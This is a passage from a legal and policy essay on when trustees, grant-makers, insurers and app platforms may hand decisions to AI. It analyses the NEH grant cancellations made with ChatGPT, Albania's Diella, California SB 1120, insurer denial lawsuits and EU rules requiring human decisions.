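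Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) makes a more limited proposal, about company directors rather than trustees. An AI would sit on the board as an independent director alongside human directors, with duties of care and loyalty adapted to it. Li borrows an argument from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote that society needs compassionate judgement rather than compassionate judges. On this view, an AI should be judged by whether it achieves what fiduciary law is meant to achieve.

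Li concedes that AI has difficulty with complex ethical dilemmas and could become a "super director" that dominates the board. The danger of domination may be greater in a family trust. A company's directors can outvote an AI, but the trustees of an English private trust must normally act unanimously, so an AI co-trustee could block any payment it did not approve.

Lloyd Brown rejects both proposals in *AI and trusteeship* (2025). Brown would let AI keep records, analyse markets and calculate what each beneficiary is due, but would leave every task that needs discretion to a human trustee, "no matter how advanced AI becomes".

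### How well Brown's reasons hold up

Some of Brown's reasons, including his argument that an AI can't owe a duty of loyalty, rest on its lack of legal personality. That describes the present law well, but Parliament could change the law, and Murphy and Hirsch's company already gets round much of it. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would place fiduciary duties on whoever deploys the AI, so the AI would need no legal personality. Its lack of personality therefore means that someone else must answer for its decisions, but doesn't rule out letting the AI make them.

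Other reasons depend on what AI can do, and these have become less convincing. Brown's best example is *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), in which a man was due to inherit 46/80 of a company that owned a hotel. The company was worth about £3 million, so his share seemed to be worth about £1.7 million. But 46/80 is a majority, so if the trustees had handed over the shares, he would have gained control of the company and received more than his fair share of its value. To be fair to the other five beneficiaries, the court had the shares sold and the money divided.

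Brown says current AI cannot make this sort of judgement but reports no test of any system on it. The reasoning is short once one knows that a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority stake, and the leading models of late 2026 solve much harder problems.

Brown also worries that an AI would sell to the highest bidder, even one who might not be able to pay, or recommend shares in a company without noticing that a trustee owned part of it. These criticisms are fair for software that maximises a single number. A language model can take a bidder's finances or a trustee's shareholdings into account if someone gives it the information. The trustees would have to make sure it had a list of their interests, as they would with a human adviser.

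Brown has a stronger case on false statements and hidden reasoning. Language models still make up facts, and the explanation a model gives may not describe how it reached its answer. Daniel and Priya should check any fact that would change their decision, such as the purpose of the cousin's surgery. Hidden reasoning is a weaker objection than it seems, because for more than 150 years English law has allowed human trustees to keep their reasons private. In any case, a limitation of current systems can't justify a rule meant to hold however good they become.

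Brown's last reason is that he sees the office of trustee as a matter of human conscience. He cites *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord would not renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself, and the court made him give up the profits. The case is a poor fit for AI because the strict rule guards against a trustee's temptation to profit, and an AI has nothing to gain from a market lease. The company that supplies the AI might gain from one, so the rule should apply to the supplier.

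Conscience matters more when Tom and Nina both have good claims. Volokh's argument assumes that people can recognise good judgement. They often can in investment, but there is no agreed standard for weighing a shop against medical bills. It therefore matters that the person who chooses is someone Ruth trusted, who can meet Nina and has to live with the result. A bank can be a trustee although it has no conscience, but people at the bank still make the decision.

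This supports Brown's conclusion about distribution but not his general ban on discretionary tasks, which would bring back something close to the line Parliament abandoned in 2000.

### When the settlor gives permission

A settlor can authorise trustees to delegate even their decisions about distribution, so Ruth could have included a clause in her will allowing this. Such a clause should expressly mention AI and name a person or company that takes responsibility for the AI's decisions.

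American law has gone further in splitting up the trustee's job. In a directed trust, the settlor gives some of the trustee's powers to someone else, called a trust director, and the trustee follows the director's instructions. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) counts 47 states that allow this. In many places the director need not owe fiduciary duties, and the trustee is not liable for obeying. Murphy suggests making a settlor-trained AI a trust director as one way to give it authority.

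In a hypothetical by Erskine, an estate lawyer, a settlor creates a trust, keeps it secret from the beneficiaries and appoints a director who owes them no duties. The director lets an AI run the investments, the trustee follows the director's instructions, and the AI harms the beneficiaries. Erskine considers all this lawful in several American jurisdictions. The example combines the most permissive rules available, but the same structure could be used for distributions. Nina might then have nobody to sue, and might not know that she had lost anything.

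So "never delegate" means "never delegate without permission from whoever gave you the power". Some duties remain even with that permission. Brown points out that a trust deed can't remove the trustees' duty to keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the rule requiring a trust to have beneficiaries was always about enforcement, because it ensured that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustees. If that is right, a settlor who lets an AI decide should still have to leave someone who can check its decisions and someone who can be held responsible for them.

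It is harder to say whether Ruth's permission could cover a decision she never imagined. In one sense it obviously could, since she didn't foresee Nina's injury either, and nobody doubts that Daniel and Priya may respond to it. Settlors give trustees discretion because they can't predict everything, so they consent to a person making the decisions rather than to each decision.

But Ruth had seen Daniel deal with things neither of them expected, so she could guess how he would handle the next one. She would know much less about how an AI would behave in a situation unlike its training data, and the supplier might replace the model after her death. Daniel can also recognise when Ruth never thought about a problem and work it out afresh. A settlor-trained AI may give an equally confident answer in Ruth's name whether her papers contain fifty relevant emails or none.

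A careful settlor could deal with some of this in the will. Ruth might let the AI decide requests of up to £2,000 for education and require it to refer anything else to the trustees. She could make the permission lapse after ten years, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, unless the trustees test the system and renew the permission. She should also state what the power is for, so that a court has something to measure the AI's decisions against. Trustees may use a power only for its proper purpose, a rule that *Not such massively discretionary trusts* (2024) treats as one of the main controls on very wide discretions.

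These limits would not answer the objection that the dead should not run their grandchildren's lives. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* observes that one generation has always had to stop deciding so that the next could learn to decide. Murphy raises a similar worry. With a human trustee, the settlor's influence fades as circumstances change and new trustees take over. A settlor-trained AI is designed to keep that influence from fading, so a time limit on its authority is probably the most useful restriction.

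### Verdict on the family trust

Under Ruth's will as written, Daniel and Priya may use a settlor-trained AI to gather facts, do the calculations and suggest an answer, but they may not let it decide between Tom and Nina. A suggestion in Ruth's name may be especially hard to reject, so they should each write down a figure before looking at the AI's.

If Ruth's will had clearly allowed the AI to decide, the criteria would allow it too. They work least well here, because they require permission only from the person who gave the power. Tom and Nina bear the risk instead of Ruth, and nobody asked them. The threshold question should therefore include a further condition that permission to let an AI distribute benefits counts only if the people affected know about it and can hold a person or company liable for the AI's breaches.

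## A chatbot used to choose which public grants to cancel

Public officials also give out money under powers that others gave them. In April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work such as historical research, museum exhibits and translations. They had used ChatGPT to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for efforts to include groups that have often been excluded.

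Grantees sued, and the government's first set of court documents left out ChatGPT. Its role came out after the judge ordered a fuller disclosure. Judge McMahon gave a detailed account of the events in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled without a trial, as American judges may when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.

### How officials chose the grants

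In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, but nobody lost a grant at this stage.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had previously worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

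Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet, one at a time, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. According to Fortune (2026), the prompt also prohibited the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". It did not define DEI, and Fox was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

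ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture. It also answered yes for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas, because the latter "focuses on veterans".

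Fox copied the explanations into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, without telling him where they came from. On 1 April McDonald replied that a grant should continue if the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name at the bottom of the notices, and Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency.

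The figures in the case are counts of different things. Most come from McMahon's ruling, but the number of descriptions comes from a list of exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 grants, about $322 million | Grants from President Biden's term on Cavanaugh's list of 12 March, and the money still unpaid |
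| 1,162 | Grant descriptions that Fox put to ChatGPT |
| 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists for cancellation |
| 1,057 | Grants that officials cancelled because of a DEI label |
| About 40 | Grants from Biden's term that survived |
| Over $100 million | The value of the cancelled grants, according to the court |
| $163 million | The saving that DOGE announced in May 2025 |

### What the officials testified

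Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read the short descriptions and looked at the sums, but had not read any applications. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". Yet neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with an explanation from ChatGPT and kept the grant.

McDonald testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was a suitable tool for the task. He was shown some of the explanations and agreed that they did not make sense, but still maintained that he "was the final decider". McMahon, who called his signature a "fig leaf", did not accept this because McDonald's own email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

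### What the court decided

Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Blocked From Canceling Grants at Humanities Endowment* (2025) reported that McMahon first intervened on 25 July 2025, with a temporary order in favour of the Authors Guild, a writers' association. She rejected a similar request from the American Council of Learned Societies and dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims. The Council appealed, and in September the appeal court refused to speed up the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

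On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. She also held that the officials had violated the right to free speech by cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint or their link with the previous administration. They had violated equal protection, she found, by using race, religion, sex and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel. The government must withdraw the notices and may not rely on them to spend the money elsewhere, but the order does not require it to pay the grantees at once. Because the decision comes from a trial court, it does not bind judges in other cases.

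The government argued that any choice based on viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that an AI system's labels become the government's own when officials adopt them.

McMahon did not rule on whether officials may use a chatbot to screen grants. The plaintiffs' claim that bears most directly on automated screening was that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one, but she declined jurisdiction over it. The American Council of Learned Societies' amended complaint, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), also alleged that officials had ignored how far grantees relied on the agency. McMahon's three grounds do not depend on that allegation, which also concerned how officials had reached their decision.

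Some other points in the case also remain unproven. McMahon refused to penalise the government for lost messages because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials meant to keep them out of court or that the loss had harmed the case. She suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons simply because it inferred that Fox wanted them. This is plausible, since the prompt covered any relation at all, but the ruling cites no test of it, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no.

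### The criteria at each step

Much of this case can be settled on the threshold question, without considering AI. Congress gave the power to make grants to NEH's chairperson, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council that includes twenty-six private citizens. Congress also set terms for delegation. The council may let the chairperson decide alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but must review those decisions afterwards. No statute gave DOGE any such power, so Fox and Cavanaugh would have failed the threshold question even if they had read every application themselves.

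To see what the criteria imply about AI, suppose McDonald had been in charge, had lawful grounds for ending some grants, and had used ChatGPT the way Fox did.

His first task would have been to set the standard for cancelling a grant. That standard largely determines who loses one, so under the gain-or-loss test people should set it. Fox wrote the question, but he left ChatGPT to work out what DEI meant and what counted as relating to it, and those choices determined whether a Dutch colonial house could lose its grant.

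If McDonald had decided to cancel every grant whose financial report was more than ninety days late, an agent could have picked them out. But it should not have decided whether a whaling museum relates to DEI, because someone first has to decide what counts as relating to DEI.

People should also keep the choice of which grants to end. An agent could have helped McDonald by finding the original applications, adding up unpaid sums and pointing out where two similar projects had received different labels. He would then have had to consider the grants himself, or adopt a rule precise enough to decide them in bulk. Fox and Cavanaugh may have met the low standard in *Pitt v Holt* for some of the grants, because they knew that they had a choice and had at least read the descriptions. But the choice was McDonald's to make, and for the most part he only allowed them to use his name.

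Sending the notices is a ministerial act if a person has actually decided to cancel the grants. An agent may fill in names and dates, but it should take the reasons from the person who decided. NEH grantees received notices that their grants failed to comply with the terms of the award, although DOGE had made no such finding about any particular grantee.

The notices also needed checking before they went out because some of the harm was hard to undo. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor with a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, alleged that NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Even if a court restores such a grant, it cannot easily undo the leave a scholar has already arranged.

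### When a label is already the decision

A person who sorts files into two piles may be doing clerical work or deciding the cases, depending on how much the standard leaves to their judgment and what happens to each pile afterwards.

NEH's standard was so vague that its staff and ChatGPT could classify the same grant differently without either misreading the rule. Staff had marked some grants as not applicable, and ChatGPT then gave reasons for calling them DEI. Part of the difference came from Fox's prompt, because the phrase "relate at all" encourages a yes. The prompt's wording was therefore an important part of the decision, which is another reason the person who holds the power should approve it.

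A DEI label on DOGE's lists was enough to end a grant, unlike the staff's ratings, which were made under much the same vague standard. Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. When a classifier has to interpret the standard and its label settles the outcome, the classification is already a dispositive decision, even if somebody else signs the letter.

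There is no evidence that Fox meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's labels before he acted on them. He testified a year later that he agreed with several, including the label on a film about the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust, but that does not show that he considered them at the time. McMahon ruled that the labels belonged to the government, so the government must answer for them, but her findings suggest that no person thought about each grant.

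A better objection is that ChatGPT may have changed few of the outcomes. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate", and officials cancelled about 97% of the grants on their lists. If 1,057 of the 1,477 cancelled grants had a DEI label, about 420 did not. Only about 40 grants survived, so fewer than one in ten grants without the label did. For most grantees, then, a yes from ChatGPT gave officials a reason for a cancellation they would probably have made anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when officials sincerely rely on a chatbot to choose. It is better evidence of how easily a chatbot can produce more than a thousand individual reasons, which make a bulk cancellation look like separate decisions.

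An organisation can test in advance whether its standard is precise enough to delegate to an agent. Suppose a foundation wants to stop funding "projects that are no longer active". Two members of staff independently apply that standard to the same 100 grants and disagree about 18. In 13 of those cases, one of them misread the file. In the other five, both read it correctly but disagreed about whether a project is active while its leader is on sick leave. The foundation could test an agent for misreadings and correct them. Whether a project counts as active during sick leave is for the trustees to decide, and the agent can then apply their decision. The test can miss gaps in the standard, because two colleagues with similar views may fill a gap in the same way without noticing it.

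### Why charities have a different rule

The gain-or-loss test is harder to apply to a public grant programme than to Ruth's trust. Congress set up NEH for the public, so a scholar with a grant could be someone the programme is meant to support, like Tom, or someone paid to supply the public with a book. If she is a supplier, the test would protect her no more than it protects a tenant of the trust's flat.

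English law avoids this problem for charitable trusts because section 11(3) of the *Trustee Act 2000* lists the functions that trustees may delegate, so the test is not whether a function distributes assets. Trustees may authorise an agent to carry out a decision they have already taken, to invest (which includes managing land held as an investment) and to raise funds. A minister can add to the list by order. Trustees must keep all other functions unless the trust's own terms allow them to delegate more.

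In a charity, a ban on delegating the distribution of property would protect too little. A charitable trust that runs a school might never give any of its property to a pupil, but its trustees decide which children the school is for and what kind of education it offers. Unlike investment and fundraising, which only provide the means, these decisions carry out the purpose for which donors gave the money, so they are the charity's equivalent of choosing between Tom and Nina.

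The exception for some kinds of trade follows the same reasoning. A charity that trains blind people to make furniture may let an agent run a Christmas-card business that raises money for it. But if all the profits from its furniture workshop go to the charity and its beneficiaries do most of the work there, it may not use the fundraising power to let an agent run the workshop, because running it is part of the charitable purpose.

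The approach of section 11(3) suits any body that exists to give out money, although the section itself does not apply to NEH or to English charities that are companies rather than trusts. NEH carries out its purpose by awarding and cancelling grants, so under a similar rule its chairperson would keep both functions, regardless of how the grantees were classed.

### A list of permissions or a list of prohibitions

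A list of prohibitions lets an organisation delegate anything that nobody thought to forbid. The Law Commission almost overlooked the appointment of trustees. The danger is greater with AI because a new tool may split a familiar decision into parts that nobody has named before. Someone at NEH could have argued that labelling a grant does not distribute anything. The words "relating to" in section 11(2) might cover the labelling, but a list of permissions would require the official to show that ChatGPT was carrying out a decision already taken. That would be hard, since nobody had decided what DEI covered.

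The permission to carry out decisions can still become a loophole. An official could say that the president had decided to end DEI grants and that everything afterwards just carried out that decision. A vague enough decision would then authorise almost any delegation. A grant-making body should therefore treat a decision as made only if it settles the individual case. The test with two members of staff can help to establish whether it does.

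A list of permissions also has a drawback. A museum charity might need special wording in its trust deed to let an AI agent plan the layout of its galleries, because showing the collection is its purpose, even though few visitors would object. This drawback is easier to justify when decisions affect whether particular people receive money. A grant-making body could therefore use a list of permissions for every step from application to the award, refusal or cancellation of a grant, and a list of prohibitions for its investments, buildings and computers.

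### Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI system a more prominent role in public spending, at least in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the system, Diella, would be the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama said decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step and would be free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

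Diella received its title before making any known decision. In the months after the announcement, the government did not identify a contract that Diella had awarded and gave few details of how people would oversee the system. Diella's early record therefore provides little evidence of how well an AI chooses suppliers.

Under the criteria, choosing a supplier is easier to delegate than cancelling a research grant. A government does not hold its buying power for the benefit of bidders, and it can check many purchases against an outside standard, such as the price of the same medicine elsewhere. A list of permissions modelled on section 11(3) would be too strict for ordinary purchases of this kind. But if Albanian law reserves an award to an official, Diella still could not make it under the threshold question.

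People should also keep control of who can change the system. Diella's inability to take a bribe offers little protection if an official can alter its instructions for scoring bids. The authority test covers the appointment of people who can make such changes, and the reach test would stop Diella from widening its own powers. The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's choices but, like McDonald's signature, does not establish that he or anyone else will consider them.

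### Verdict on the grants chatbot

NEH's chairperson could let an AI system gather facts, apply a complete standard and send notices, but he should not let it decide what the standard means when its label will end a grant. Fox and Cavanaugh had no authority to use it for this purpose.

The criteria fail on the part of the process that involved no AI. Fox chose the words for his keyword search himself, and a computer can check whether a description contains "gay" or "tribal" without any judgement. If McDonald had considered that list and adopted it as his rule, software could have applied it under all four tests and the genuine-decision requirement. But McMahon found that the keywords sorted grants by traits that the constitution protects. The criteria can show that a person with the right authority made a decision, but that person can still use the authority to discriminate, and software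 can apply a precise discriminatory rule faster than a person can.

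## Automated refusals of medical claims and dismissals of workers

No statute dealt with NEH's use of a chatbot, but legislatures have required a person to make the decision in two other settings. California does not let software deny medical care as unnecessary, and the European Union requires a person to decide whether to suspend a driver or courier from an app. Neither legislature was applying trust law, so their choices are a useful check on the criteria.

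### California's rule on refusing medical care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has limited how insurers may use AI in these decisions. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (*California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

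An agent modifies a request if it approves ten days of therapy when the doctor asked for twenty, and may delay one if it keeps asking for documents it doesn't need. Insurers must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information they need, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. When they refuse, they must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

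The Act is less strict about approvals. Staff without a clinical licence may approve a request, and the Act doesn't expressly prohibit software from doing the same. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but it probably doesn't cover approvals, because it refers back to a provision that covers only refusals and changes.

California law already gave these decisions to licensed clinicians, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Act added that the software must take account of the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. It also specified what the clinician must consider, much as trust law does for trustees.

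An insurer saves money each time it refuses a claim, so patients need someone who can be held to professional standards to take responsibility for the refusal. This is a better reason for a permanent rule than the one supporters gave in a statement on the California State Senate's website, that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs. That argument is weak because an insurer can give software the whole record, and the software keeps improving.

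### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

A doctor's signature does little to protect patients if the doctor has not looked at the claim. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal using a system called PxDx. The system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna says PxDx is a simple tool for paying routine claims faster. Patients sued, and the company was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

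PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent. A patient may need a test for a reason that is not on Cigna's list, and a doctor can't find that reason in 1.2 seconds. If the list had been a complete rule, software could have applied it and the signatures would have added nothing.

nH Predict, the UnitedHealth system in dispute, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. His plan was part of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

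UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But Potter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have had almost no discretion if the target applied to each patient, though more if it applied to the average stay.

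The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the alleged share of appeals that succeeded, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 refusals, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower.

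The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme but still troubling. Potter reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. About 2.8 million refusals therefore stood without review by anyone outside the original decision.

By autumn 2026 the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth's refusals were wrong. Judge John Tunheim had held that federal law displaced several state-law claims but let the contract claims continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include records of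 whether the designers meant the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) sets out the objections.

The contract claims come close to the threshold question of whether the decision could be delegated to software at all. *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026), explains that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. If UnitedHealth promised its members a clinician's decision, it had no permission to give that decision to software, however accurate.

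### Suspending workers from an app

About 43 million people in the European Union (EU) work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. An app can instantly end a worker's income by closing their account. Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 therefore requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also covers any other decision that does equivalent harm.

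Other articles make it harder for that human's role to be a formality. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for doing so. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and, if she asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

Article 10(5) is still open to evasion, because a platform can cut a worker's income without suspending or closing their account. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even through illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A rider whose offers fall from forty a week to three has arguably suffered harm equivalent to a suspension,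 but it is less clear whether a fall to thirty would count.

A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their state has done so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that unions also warned that some governments planned to weaken their existing labour laws.

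### General rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, still protects workers in the other states. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

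A company can't escape Article 22 just by having someone else act on the computer's output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the German agency SCHUFA was making an automated decision when it produced a credit score, if a lender relied heavily on that score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning would count against an insurer whose staff nearly always follow a predicted number of days.

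In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking this rule between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A summary by the French regulator CNIL, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention.

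Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent removals and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber used the number to argue that the fine was disproportionate. At ten minutes each, a person could have considered all 126 cases in only 21 hours, though the suspensions for suspected fraud would have added to that.

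The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect in February 2026, companies may make many significant decisions solely by automated means, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions using sensitive data, including health data, but most others need human involvement only if someone asks for it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

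Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk uses include deciding whether to end someone's employment, but a private insurer's review of medical claims is not clearly on the list. Article 14 is not yet binding. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as managing workers.

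| Rule | What people must do | Does it cover approvals? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | Decide refusals, delays and changes based on medical necessity | Probably not | In force |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Decide suspensions, removals and similar harm | No | Four states met the deadline |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the effect is significant | In force |
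| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Intervene on request in most automated significant decisions | Yes, if the effect is significant | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | Yes | Postponed |

### Refusals and approvals

SB 1120 and Article 10(5) reserve for humans only the decisions that hurt the person who receives them. Trust law requires trustees to make favorable decisions themselves too. Daniel and Priya must decide whether to make a payment to Tom even if they are certain to approve it, because money that goes to him can't go to Nina.

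Automated approval suits a health insurer because paying for one patient's knee operation does not use up another patient's cover. The patient and her doctor both want the approval. The insurer bears most of the cost of a mistaken approval and can check its own software.

The one-sided rule works badly when there is a fixed amount to share out. If the hardship fund has forty applicants and money for eight grants, and its agent may approve applications alone, the agent can use up the money by approving eight. The other thirty-two applicants then get nothing. A human may sign their refusals, but only after the money has run out, so no person has chosen between the applicants.

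Something similar can happen on a delivery app. Suppose 1,000 riders share 10,000 deliveries a week, an average of ten each. If an agent approves 250 new riders and demand stays the same, the average falls to eight. Existing riders lose a fifth of their work on average, although the agent has not suspended anyone.

Approvals can also endanger other people, as when an agent restores the account of a driver whom a passenger has accused of assault. Article 10(5) does not require a human to make that decision, but it does require a human to make the decision to suspend the driver, even in an emergency. A platform that operates at night therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to suspend drivers.

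### Ten thousand claims a month

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and refuses 800 (8%), all on grounds of medical necessity. If a clinician needs ten minutes to properly consider each refusal, the 800 take 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours. If a clinician can spend 120 hours a month reading files, the insurer needs slightly more than one full-time reviewer. At 1.2 seconds each, the same 800 refusals would take 16 minutes.

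| What clinicians consider | Claims a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that patients contest, at 12% | 96 | 16 |
| All refusals | 800 | 133 |
| All refusals and a random 300 approvals | 1,100 | 183 |
| Every claim | 10,000 | 1,667 |

Considering every claim would take about fourteen reviewers. If the insurer spread the same 133 hours over all 10,000 claims, each claim would get 48 seconds. A rule that reserved every decision for clinicians could therefore leave the refused patients worse off, because clinicians would spend most of their time approving claims. It would also make the other 9,200 patients wait for an answer that software could have given at once.

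Reviewing every approval would not save much money either. Suppose 3% of the 9,200 approvals are mistakes that cost the insurer $400 each, or about $110,000 for all 276. Reviewing every approval would take 1,533 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $153,000, so the insurer would lose money even if the review caught every mistake. Reviewing a random sample of 300 would take 50 hours and should turn up about nine mistakes, which is enough to warn the insurer that the software has started approving the wrong claims.

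Waiting for patients to complain is the cheapest option, but it misses most of the errors. If 12% of the 800 patients refused each month contest the decision and 80% of them win, the insurer corrects 77 refusals. If a quarter of the 704 uncontested refusals are also wrong, another 176 patients go without care they were entitled to. The United Kingdom's approach to most automated decisions has this weakness, because a human gets involved only if the person affected asks.

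The 133 hours is a minimum, because clinicians have to consider every refusal the software proposes, including those they overturn. If they overturn one in five, the software must propose 1,000 refusals to produce 800, and the review takes 167 hours. Insurers in California refused about a quarter of claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). At that rate the example insurer would need 417 hours, although some of those refusals probably had nothing to do with medical necessity.

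The cost of reviewing refusals also affects which claims are worth refusing. Ten minutes of a clinician's time costs about $17, so the insurer would do better to pay a $15 claim than to contest it. That $17 would not deter the insurer from refusing a $12,000 rehabilitation stay.

### Entitlement and discretion

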